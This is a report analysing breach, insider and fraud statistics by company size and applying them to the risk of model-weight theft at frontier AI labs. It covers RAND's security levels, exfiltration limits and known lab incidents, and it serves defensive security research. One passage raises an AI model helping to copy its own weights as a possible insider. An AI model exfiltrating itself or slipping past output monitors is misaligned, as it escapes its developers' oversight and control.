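If these kinds of exposure matter, they should affect how attackers get in. The Cyentia Institute sorts its incidents by entry method, using categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An incident can involve more than one technique. Among incidents from 2024 with an identified technique, 46% involved a valid account, usually with stolen credentials, 34% an attack on a public-facing application such as a website, 28% phishing, and 12% abuse of a trusted relationship with an outside company.

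Valid accounts are the most common way in for companies of every size, but the other methods and the trends differ.

| Entry method | Pattern by yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Valid accounts | Falling in recent years below $10 billion, rising sharply above it |
| Phishing | Most common below $100 million, less common in each higher group |
| Attacks on public-facing applications | Most common below $100 million, less common in each higher group |
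| Trusted relationships | Disproportionately common at larger companies |

Attacks on web applications have risen sixfold among smaller companies, while attacks through third-party relationships have doubled among large ones. This fits the evidence on density, because attackers have more reason to log in with a stolen password or go through a supplier if a smaller share of a large company's websites have severe flaws. But the Cyentia Institute's "trusted relationship" category also includes some misuse by insiders and contractors, so not all of these incidents began with a supplier.

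The result for suppliers can be consistent with Verizon's 55% for small organizations because the two sources measure different things. An attack through a trusted relationship uses access that the victim gave to an outside company, and large companies give such access to more outside companies. Verizon also counts data stored with a supplier and flaws in purchased software, which expose small firms as much as large ones.

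The results for phishing and applications are harder to reconcile. The Cyentia Institute found that phishing and web attacks are more typical of small companies. But in Verizon's data, phishing was the entry method in 9% of small organizations' breaches, compared with 16% overall, and exploited flaws were the entry method in 26%, compared with 31%. Verizon's small-organization cases seem to be mostly ransomware, and about half of them don't involve any of the three entry methods it lists for such organizations. Many victims may never have found out how the criminals got in, which would lower all the percentages. Cyentia's finding is plausible, but it needs better support than Verizon's data provide.

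These percentages are shares of incidents, not rates per company. Phishing can therefore make up a smaller share of incidents at a large company than at a small one and still hit the large company more often.

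## Reading insider-threat surveys against headcount

An employee who wants to steal data may not need an unpatched server or a stolen password, because their job already gives them access. Each new hire is another person who could misuse that access or make a mistake with it, so larger organizations should have more insider incidents.

In the main survey of what insider incidents cost, organizations with more than 75,000 employees spend about three times as much on them as those with fewer than 500, which is far less per employee. But the survey includes only organizations that had an incident, and most of the incidents it counts are not thefts by employees.

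### What surveys count as an insider incident

Surveys often add together three kinds of incident that need different defences:

- **Malicious insiders:** a salesperson copies the customer list before joining a competitor.
- **Careless insiders:** a payroll clerk emails everyone's salaries to the wrong address.
- **Stolen accounts:** a criminal abroad logs in with an engineer's password.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by the security company DTEX, counts all three. The researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations.

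| Type | Share of incidents | Incidents per organization | Cost per incident | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless insiders | 53% | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insiders | 27% | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen accounts | 20% | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The average organization spent $19.5 million in a year, but only about a quarter of that was for malicious insiders. (The incidents in the table add up to about 25 per organization. The study's total of 7,490 incidents implies only 21, and it isn't clear why.)

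Carelessness can still expose an organization's most valuable data. Verizon analysed alerts from software that detects sensitive data leaving a company. Source code was by far the most common type of data that employees sent to unauthorized AI tools, and research or technical documents appeared in 3.2% of cases.

Verizon treats a login with a stolen password as an outsider's attack. It separates employees' mistakes (1,750 breaches in the 2026 edition) from "privilege misuse", the deliberate use of legitimate access for an improper purpose (766 breaches). Misuse makes up 30% of the two combined. Excluding incidents involving stolen accounts, malicious insiders cause 31% of the incidents in Ponemon Institute's study, so the two sources appear to agree closely.

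But the match is partly luck. In 60% of the misuse cases where Verizon knew the motive, it was convenience. For example, an employee might email company files to a personal account to work from home. Ponemon Institute would probably classify that as negligence. If the known motives are typical, reclassifying the convenience cases would cut the malicious share of Verizon's insider breaches from 30% to about 12%.

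### Cost per employee

Ponemon Institute gives average costs for its smallest and largest organizations.

| | Fewer than 500 employees | More than 75,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $8.9 million | $28.4 million |
| Cost per employee | At least $17,800 | At most $379 |

The cost per employee is therefore at least 47 times as high at the smallest organizations. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* gives 500 as the low end of the headcount range. If the smallest organizations in the study had about 500 employees, their cost per employee would be about $17,800, while at 100 employees it would be $89,000.

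Ponemon Institute's summary describes the $8.9 million as the cost of dealing with "an insider incident". That would be more than ten times the study's average cost per incident, so the figure is almost certainly an annual total.

Even as a yearly total, the survey's figure for insider incidents can't be normal for a small company. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, a company with 500 employees would be spending about 9% of its revenue on these incidents every year. Chubb's US claims cost an average of about $2,000 a year per policy for companies with under $100 million in revenue. Insurance covers fewer kinds of cost, and Chubb's average includes companies that had no incident, but the survey's figure is more than 4,000 times as large.

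Part of the explanation is that the Ponemon Institute's cost figure includes monitoring, surveillance and staff time as well as losses. Technology makes up 30% of the total, so a company that buys better monitoring software could have a higher insider cost without having more incidents. Some of this spending is also fixed, so the cost per employee would be lower at larger companies even if employees everywhere behaved the same way.

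The study's savings estimates are also hard to apply to small organizations. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) estimates that insider-risk management programmes avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. To save that much, a small organization would have to eliminate nearly all of its $8.9 million in costs. DTEX sells software for such programmes, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

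### Why the survey can't give an incident rate

Like IBM's study of breach costs, Ponemon Institute's includes only victims, in this case organizations with at least one material insider event (one with significant consequences). Estimating how common incidents are among organizations in general requires another number:

*incidents per organization = share of organizations with an incident × average number among those organizations*

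Ponemon Institute supplies only the last term. Other surveys give very different values for the share of organizations affected. In PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026), 33% of respondents reported an insider-related incident in the past 12 months. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* gives a share of 90% in its headline, based on a survey by Gurucul, another security vendor. Multiplying those shares by Ponemon Institute's average of 25 incidents gives about 8 and 23 incidents per organization. Neither result is reliable, because the surveys probably don't count the same events.

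The entry condition also distorts comparisons by size. If every employee had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a material event, only about 5% of firms with 50 employees would qualify for the survey, but practically every company with 75,000 would. Including the other 95% of small firms would cut the average cost for small firms by a factor of about 20 and leave the largest companies' average unchanged. So the survey exaggerates the cost per employee much more for small organizations than for large ones.

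The study also can't show whether insider incidents are becoming more widespread. The share of participants with at least 21 incidents a year rose from 57% to 68% between editions, but the sample never included organizations without incidents.

### Why privilege misuse has a falling share of breaches

Insider wrongdoing seems to be declining in Verizon's case files. The counts in the next table come from *Privilege Misuse* (2024), a chapter of Verizon's 2024 report, and from the two later editions of that report. ASIS's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) gives the total for 2024.

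| Edition | Privilege misuse | All breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 854 | 10,626 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 757 | 12,195 | 6.2% |
| 2026 | 766 | 22,625 | 3.4% |

The cover of the 2026 edition gives 8%, 7% and 3%. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gave 6% for its own year, so Verizon may have revised the older data.

The share fell by more than half, but the number of misuse cases fell by only 10%. The share dropped mostly because the total more than doubled. If Verizon had recorded 854 misuse cases again in 2026, their share would still have dropped to 3.8%.

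Ransomware is the obvious candidate for the extra breaches, since its share rose from 44% in the 2025 edition to 48% in 2026. If those percentages apply to all breaches, ransomware cases rose from about 5,400 to 10,900. Adding only those 5,500 extra cases to the 2025 total would have lowered the misuse share from 6.2% to 4.3%, so growth in ransomware could explain about two-thirds of the latest fall in that share. Among breaches without ransomware, misuse still fell from about 11% to 6.5%.

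Verizon acknowledges that some of the remaining fall may come from changes in who contributes cases and how well they can detect malicious insiders. The mix of victims also changed abruptly, which makes the 2025 edition hard to compare with the next one. Large organizations accounted for 21% of breaches where the victim's size was known in the 2025 edition, and 6% a year later.

The reported motives vary even more from year to year. Espionage, which for Verizon includes taking data to a competitor or using it to start one, was a motive in 46% of misuse breaches in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Convenience rose from 2% in 2025 to 60% in 2026. The 2025 breakdown of motives covers only 103 breaches, so one new contributor with a few dozen similar cases could change it substantially.

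The Cyentia Institute also finds that insider misuse has fallen markedly as a share of incidents since 2009 and has never ranked above fourth among the nine incident types. Cyentia suggests that remote attacks are easier to carry out on a large scale, and that data-handling rules and encryption have made hands-on theft harder. Both explanations are plausible. But the number of publicly recorded incidents grew nearly sevenfold, so the number of insider cases fell only if their share dropped by more than 85%. Ransomware rose sharply over the same period, which would have lowered the insider share even if employees stole as much as before.

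### Employee fraud at small and large organizations

Neither Verizon nor Cyentia separates insider misuse by organization size in a usable way. Verizon's figures for small organizations contain almost no insiders, probably because records are missing. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is the closest large collection of cases that does compare sizes. It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers through schemes such as false invoices, bribes and stolen stock.

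| Employees | Median loss per case |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | $126,000 |
| 100–999 | $110,000 |
| 1,000–9,999 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 or more | $123,000 |

The median loss hardly changes with organization size, so small organizations lose far more per employee. A typical case costs at least $1,260 per employee in the smallest group and at most about $12 in the largest.

These cases are larger than typical frauds because ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and 29% of the examiners had handled more than 20 cases in two years. Small firms' losses may be especially exaggerated, because a shop owner who catches a cashier taking £300 will probably dismiss them without hiring a fraud examiner.

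Small organizations have far fewer controls against fraud. The table compares how common some of these controls are and gives the median loss with and without each one, for organizations of all sizes combined.

| Control | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more | Median loss with control | Median loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 24% | 85% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
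| Internal audit department | 38% | 92% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Fraud training for employees | 25% | 77% | $85,000 | $141,000 |
| Management review | 41% | 79% | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Proactive data monitoring | 17% | 58% | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | $74,000 | $149,000 |

The last two columns show that losses are much lower where these controls exist. Organization size alone can't explain the difference, because losses barely vary with size. Better management in general might explain it, or the controls could work by exposing frauds sooner. The median fraud lasted 8 months at organizations with surprise audits and 16 months at those without.

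The largest organizations lose about as much per case as the smallest. If the controls do reduce losses, this is probably because employees at the largest ones have access to more money. A purchasing manager at a company with 20,000 employees may approve more spending in a week than a small firm spends in a year.

The kinds of fraud also differ. Cheque and payment tampering occurred in 18% of cases at organizations with fewer than 100 employees and 8% at larger ones. Skimming (taking money before anyone records it) occurred in 17% and 6% of cases, respectively. Both are easier when one bookkeeper receives the payments, writes the cheques and checks the bank statement. Corruption was about equally common in both groups (40% and 42%).

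Many of these cases would never reach a public database. Employers referred 54% of them to the police, down from 69% in 2008. Among employers that didn't refer cases, 51% considered internal discipline sufficient and 35% feared bad publicity. If employers have become similarly reluctant to report data theft, some of the decline in Cyentia's public record could be due to less disclosure.

### Workers hired under false identities

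North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under stolen identities don't fit neatly into any of the three insider types. The employer knowingly gives them an account, but they are impostors from the first day. Accomplices in the country where the worker claims to live keep the employer's laptops running.

Verizon estimates that these workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, with a typical worker using three to five at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, and Verizon describes the number as probably in the low thousands, with considerable uncertainty. Neither figure is a count of affected employers, because some workers hold several jobs at once and some identities may never have led to a job.

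Most of the activity Verizon found was aimed at earning salaries. Verizon could not substantiate suggestions that the workers also give North Korean hacking groups access to their employers. But a US indictment quoted in its 2025 edition describes workers who stole source code and threatened to leak it unless the employer paid.

Nobody has shown whether large or small employers hire more impostors for remote programming jobs, and employers don't have to disclose that they hired one. Large companies fill more of these jobs, so they probably receive more fraudulent applications. A start-up may check identities less carefully and may give a new programmer access to all its code in the first week. Good performance doesn't rule out fraud, since some employers found that the impostors were among their best recent hires.

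### Insider incidents per organization and per employee

The number of potentially risky employees grows with headcount, even if people at large organizations are no less trustworthy. NetClean, one of Verizon's contributors, monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that about one employee in 500 had used one to view extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Verizon worries that an outsider could blackmail such a person into helping with an attack. At that rate, a firm with 50 employees has about a 10% chance of employing at least one such person, while a company with 5,000 would have about ten on average. Very few of them will be blackmailed, but the number of employees with debts or a grudge grows with headcount in the same way.

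Headcount can also understate the number of insiders. Business partners, whom a company's staff numbers wouldn't include, were involved in 10% of the misuse breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition.

Slightly more than half of ACFE's fraud cases were at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. As a rough comparison, if we divide the cases by the same US firm and employee counts used for Verizon's breaches, large organizations had roughly 700 times as many cases per firm as smaller ones, but about the same number per employee. For breaches of all kinds, large organizations had only one-sixteenth as many per employee as smaller ones. Insider wrongdoing may therefore follow headcount more closely than outside attacks do, which would make sense if each employee is a separate source of risk.

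That comparison depends heavily on who submitted the cases. Most of the examiners (59%) work in-house, probably at organizations large enough to employ a fraud examiner, so ACFE is likely to miss more fraud at small firms. Each examiner could also submit only one case, however many their employer had. It's fairly safe to conclude that large organizations have more insider incidents per organization. We still don't know whether they have more or fewer per employee, and for data theft we don't have even a rough comparison like this one.

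These figures miss espionage more than any other insider threat. The typical fraud in ACFE's study went on for 12 months before anyone noticed, even though money was missing, and 43% of cases were discovered only through a tip. Copying a design can be harder to notice, because the original stays in place and the employee often has permission to open the file. Misuse breaches are also more likely than others to involve the most sensitive data. In Verizon's 2026 edition, 27% of them exposed secrets, compared with 13% of all breaches.

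Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone who resigns from a job with access to sensitive data, and reports that this check has caught numerous breaches. Organizations that do this will record more insider theft than those that don't, which is another source of detection bias. The check is also designed to catch people who take files on their way to a new job, so it would miss a spy who stays for ten years.

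## Applying the evidence to a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. A lab such as Anthropic is a large organization by headcount and revenue, and yearly rates for large organizations range from about 2% to 69% depending on the kind of incident. The chance that somebody steals the weights depends mostly on how hard a few governments try and how well the lab guards a small number of files. Breach statistics by organization size don't measure either factor, so none of those percentages is the chance of such a theft.

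### Placing Anthropic in the size groups

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes its size easier to establish than that of most private companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026 and revenue of over $6.6 million per employee in the previous 12 months. Multiplying these figures gives revenue of about $35 billion for those 12 months.

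The quarterly figures agree. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. (The $16.3 billion that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports covers six months, so it is not comparable with other companies' yearly revenue.)

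| Source | Anthropic's group | Figure for the group | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 1,000 employees | 6% | Share of breaches of known size |
| DSIT | 250 or more employees | 69% | Firms reporting any breach or attack in a year |
| DSIT | 250 or more employees | 12% | Firms reporting a non-phishing crime, three-year average |
| DSIT | 250 or more employees | 2% | Firms that lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property |
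| Cyentia Institute | $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue | 23% | Yearly chance of a publicly recorded incident |

The Cyentia figure is the study's overall probability of 9.3% multiplied by 2.49, the relative probability for this revenue tier. The study's other measure, on which companies in this tier have 77 times as many recorded incidents as the average company, gives a similar answer. At the earlier illustrative average of 0.0024 incidents a year, that is 0.18 incidents a year, or a 17% annual chance of at least one.

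OpenAI is in the same revenue tier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports growth of nearly 50% over the previous quarter, so OpenAI's revenue in those two quarters alone was about $17 billion.

Anthropic is a much larger company by revenue than by headcount. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, a company with $35 billion in revenue would have 175,000 employees. Anthropic has about as many as a mid-sized insurer, and few of the companies behind the statistics combine so much revenue with so few staff.

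The company also moves between size groups unusually fast. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, which would have made it a small organization in Verizon's report. Its revenue per employee in the year to September 2025 was $1.4 million, which puts its total revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would exceed $100 billion for the 12 months to June 2027. The Cyentia method would then give the company a yearly probability of 11% in 2025, 23% in 2026 and 32% in 2027, without any information about its attackers or defences.

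The 2% figure in the table is the closest to a theft of model weights, but it is based on only about three companies, and some of what they lost may have been worth little.

### Attackers who want one particular target

Most of the cases in these sources involve criminals who want money. A ransomware gang that can't get into one manufacturer can extort another, so a firm benefits from being harder to attack than similar firms. But a government that wants a frontier model has only a few labs to choose from, so a lab gains little protection against it from being better defended than the average company.

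In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five levels of ability and defines a matching security level for each. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes the levels. The last column is a rough judgment of how well the breach data discussed so far cover each kind of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop | Coverage in ordinary breach data |
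|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Good |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Good |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Good for criminals, poor for insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organizations | Patchy |
| 5 | Those organizations' top-priority operations | Almost none |

(For level 5, the definition asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations.)

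An attack at the top level is far beyond the abilities of a criminal gang. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for level 5, compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. For comparison, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Part of that paid for serving customers, so it isn't the price of a model, but a state could still find theft much cheaper than catching up on its own.

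One more operation also costs less than the budget suggests. RAND points out that states develop hacking tools and access in advance and use them many times. An estimate that counts the full price of each tool would make the attack look less attractive than it is.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and scores how feasible each is for each level of attacker. The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, so they don't measure a lab's yearly risk.

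More attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each operation had, say, a 5% chance of success, ten independent operations would have a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same lab aren't independent, since a defence that stops one may stop the next for the same reason, so 40% would be too high. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the strongest attackers, for which a lab most needs an estimate.

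Labs' own security commitments cover roughly the same range of attackers as ordinary breach data. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard, a tier of its safety policy, is meant to stop, including criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs in general at about RAND's level 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

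No employee survey covers another possible insider, an AI model that helps to copy its own weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves measures specific to that threat for later revisions, although many defences against state attackers would also help against a misbehaving model.

### One asset that a thief needs to copy only once

An ordinary company's data are spread over many systems, and most breaches expose part of them. A thief can use half of a customer database, but half of a model's weights is of little use without the rest. A full copy of the weights gives the thief nearly everything needed to use the model. RAND lists only two other requirements, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

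If a lab's model were stolen, the lab would still have its own copy and could keep selling access, but it would permanently lose exclusive control of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage and that a thief could remove the model's safeguards. The commercial damage shrinks as the lab trains better models. The danger from misuse may last longer, because the stolen model stays just as capable when a newer one appears.

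Loss data would record very little of this, as with other stolen secrets. In the Cyentia Institute's records, the costliest 5% of incidents at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue each cost at least $266 million, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

Concentration also helps the defender. The lab can keep weights on a limited set of machines and let most employees use the model without being able to copy it. Frontier models were already terabytes in size when RAND wrote its report, which makes them slower to steal than a list of passwords. Transferring a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. If the lab limited unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a more sophisticated version of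 this defence, which checks the model's outputs for hidden data and aims to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

Labs can't disconnect the machines, because customers need answers from the model at all hours. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for level 5 data centers that can still serve a model. The design divides the system into separate zones and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction.

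The number of people and machines that can read the model weights matters more than total headcount. Two labs with 5,000 employees each could have very different exposure if 50 people can copy the weights at one and 1,000 can at the other.

Headcount is a better guide for algorithmic insights, the techniques a lab uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these insights. A training trick may exist in code, documents and dozens of people's memories, and an employee can give it away in a conversation. The researchers expect the risk to rise with the number of employees and contractors who work with it. If, for illustration, everyone at a lab knew a secret and each person had an independent 0.01% chance of leaking it each year, the yearly chance of a leak would be 9% with 940 people and 41% with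 5,300. Restricting the secret to 200 people would lower the larger lab's chance to 2%.

### Too few labs to estimate a rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only somewhat reassuring, because there have been few frontier labs and they have not existed for long.

Suppose there were five frontier labs from 2023 to 2025, or 15 lab-years, and each had the same yearly chance *p* of a theft. The highest rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no thefts comes from

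*(1 − p)^15 = 0.05*

which gives *p* = 18%. Zero known cases are therefore compatible with any yearly rate from zero to 18%, even if every theft becomes public. If only half of thefts do, the upper limit rises to 36%. If one in five does, it is about 90%, and the absence of known thefts says almost nothing.

A low share is plausible for espionage. RAND says most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

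The calculation is even less reliable for a fast-growing company, because it treats each year as a repeat of the last. At least 82% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Over the same period, its models became more valuable to steal, and it presumably improved its security. A breach rate from 2023 would describe a company with a different staff, different systems and less valuable models.

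### Technology companies breached by states

Technology companies that hold something a government badly wants would be a better reference class than "large organizations." Three well-documented intrusions give an idea of how attacks on such companies work.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reconstructed a breach of Microsoft's email service in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A group linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which keep a user signed in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the attackers also forge tokens for organizations' accounts. They read email at 22 organizations. One of these, the US State Department, noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft. The board judged the attack preventable. At the time of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how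 the group had obtained the key.

Microsoft disclosed another intrusion in January 2024, this time by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tried common passwords until they got into an old test account without two-factor authentication. From that account they reached a test application with far too many permissions and used it to read the email of senior executives and security staff. They were inside for about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed. Microsoft later reported that the attackers had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code.

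In October 2025 F5, which makes equipment for managing network traffic, disclosed that a state-backed group had been in its systems for a long time. The attackers took some of the source code for its main product and information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet fixed. F5 has about 6,500 employees, which makes it closer in size to Anthropic than Microsoft is. The stolen source code is also more like model weights than email is.

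These cases are good evidence that a state can reach valuable assets at companies with large security teams. Like Verizon's case counts, they don't give a rate, because there is no agreed list of the companies that belong in the class. Three intrusions in three years would be 5% a year if the class had 20 companies and 1% a year if it had 100. The cases are also a biased sample, since they came to mind because the attacks succeeded and became public. A proper estimate would start with a list of likely targets and then look for intrusions at each one.

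The comparison has other limits. Microsoft has many more systems than Anthropic and holds government email, which gives spies a reason to attack it that has nothing to do with AI. Source code is also much smaller than a frontier model, so it is easier to copy unnoticed.

### Known incidents at AI labs

Enough incidents at AI labs have become public to show what kinds of things go wrong. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, involving Meta and the French start-up Mistral. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the intrusion at OpenAI in 2023 and the reported one at Anthropic in 2026. The other cases come from a US criminal trial, OpenAI's notices to its users and the security company Wiz.

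| When | Lab | What happened | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | An engineer uploaded company files to a personal account | Designs for AI chips and computing clusters |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker got into the internal messaging system | Private information about the company's technology |
| March 2023 | Meta | Somebody posted a model that Meta had shared with selected researchers | Model weights |
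| March 2023 | OpenAI | A software bug showed ChatGPT users each other's data | Chat titles and some payment details |
| January 2024 | Mistral | An employee of a customer with early access posted a model | Weights of an older model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | The company left a database open on the internet | Chat histories and access keys |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | An attacker breached Mixpanel, which analysed website use for OpenAI | Names and email addresses of some customers |
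| April 2026 | Anthropic | Unauthorized users got in through access given to a contractor | Use of the Mythos Preview model |

Two of these cases, the Meta and Mistral leaks, did involve weights. Both companies had given copies to people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, which is consistent with these leaks if "theft" means an outsider taking weights that the lab had not shared. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how well a lab protects weights it never shares, though they are a good reason to ask who has copies.

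The list is not enough to calculate breach rates by organization size. Meta had tens of thousands of employees and Mistral was less than a year old, so the two leaks of weights come from opposite ends of the size range. It also isn't clear how many labs to use as the denominator, or whether Google should count as one lab or as a company with a lab inside it. Only a few of the entries would count as serious compromises. The loss of customers' email addresses is weak evidence of how well a lab protects its weights, which it would normally keep on different systems.

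Disclosure also varies. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion within months, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it. A list of incidents compiled in 2023 would have missed it. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often in such lists partly because journalists watch them closely, and a less famous lab with the same problems might not appear at all.

### What ordinary breach data can still tell a lab

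Evidence about how attackers get in applies to a frontier AI lab better than breach rates do. Of the 38 routes to model weights that RAND lists, eight are probably open only to state-level attackers. That leaves up to 30 that criminals or insiders could also use, and a state has no reason to use a difficult method when an easier one works.

Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and three of the eight incidents at labs went through a supplier, a contractor or a customer with early access. Labs also rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, whose staff and systems then become part of the attack surface. The 48% figure is a good reason for a lab to check its suppliers before it pays for protection against rarer attacks, but it can't be used as the share of weight thefts that would involve a supplier.

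Stolen accounts matter for the same reason. Attackers got into Microsoft executives' email by guessing the password to an account that had no second factor, the kind of gap that Verizon finds in ordinary companies. If Anthropic were like the median organization in Verizon's data, where 4% of accounts had a password from an earlier breach, about 210 of its 5,300 employees would have such an account. Anthropic is probably better protected than that, but one such account is enough to put the weights at risk if it can reach a machine that holds them.

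Frontier labs probably patch slowly too. The typical organization closes about a tenth of its open flaws each month regardless of size, and a fast-growing lab keeps adding new systems. Labs are young, though, so they should have less old software.

The fixed cost of monitoring matters most when comparing labs. A minimal round-the-clock team of 11 analysts would be 0.2% of Anthropic's staff but 22% of a 50-person lab's, and both labs might hold a model that a state would like to steal. A small lab with a very capable model is therefore in an especially bad position, because it can attract the same attackers as a large lab but has a smaller security budget.

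Money doesn't solve the whole problem for a large lab, either. A lab can hire more analysts within months, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects securing hardware supply chains and facilities to take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights might need government help and would restrict how researchers travel and communicate.

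### Flaws found since the data ended

All of these sources also describe a period before AI greatly increased the number of known software flaws. Verizon's latest cases end in October 2025, DSIT finished its survey that December, and the Cyentia Institute's trends stop in 2024.

The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 publicly recorded security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

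The threat can grow even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers exploit, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If the number of new flaws affecting an organization doubled and it kept closing the same share each month, its backlog would eventually double.

The increase is partly good news. Many of these flaws existed for years before anyone recorded them, and vendors can fix the flaws they know about. States may have lost some secret ways into systems. But attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so organizations that patch slowly could be worse off than before.

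It is hard to predict how this surge will affect the gap between large and small organizations. Large ones run more kinds of software, so they have more fixes to install, while small ones often rely on automatic updates. Labs can use their own models to find flaws in their code before attackers do, but an attacker who stole those models could search the same code. If Verizon keeps the same schedule, its 2027 edition will cover November 2025 to October 2026, which includes most of the surge.
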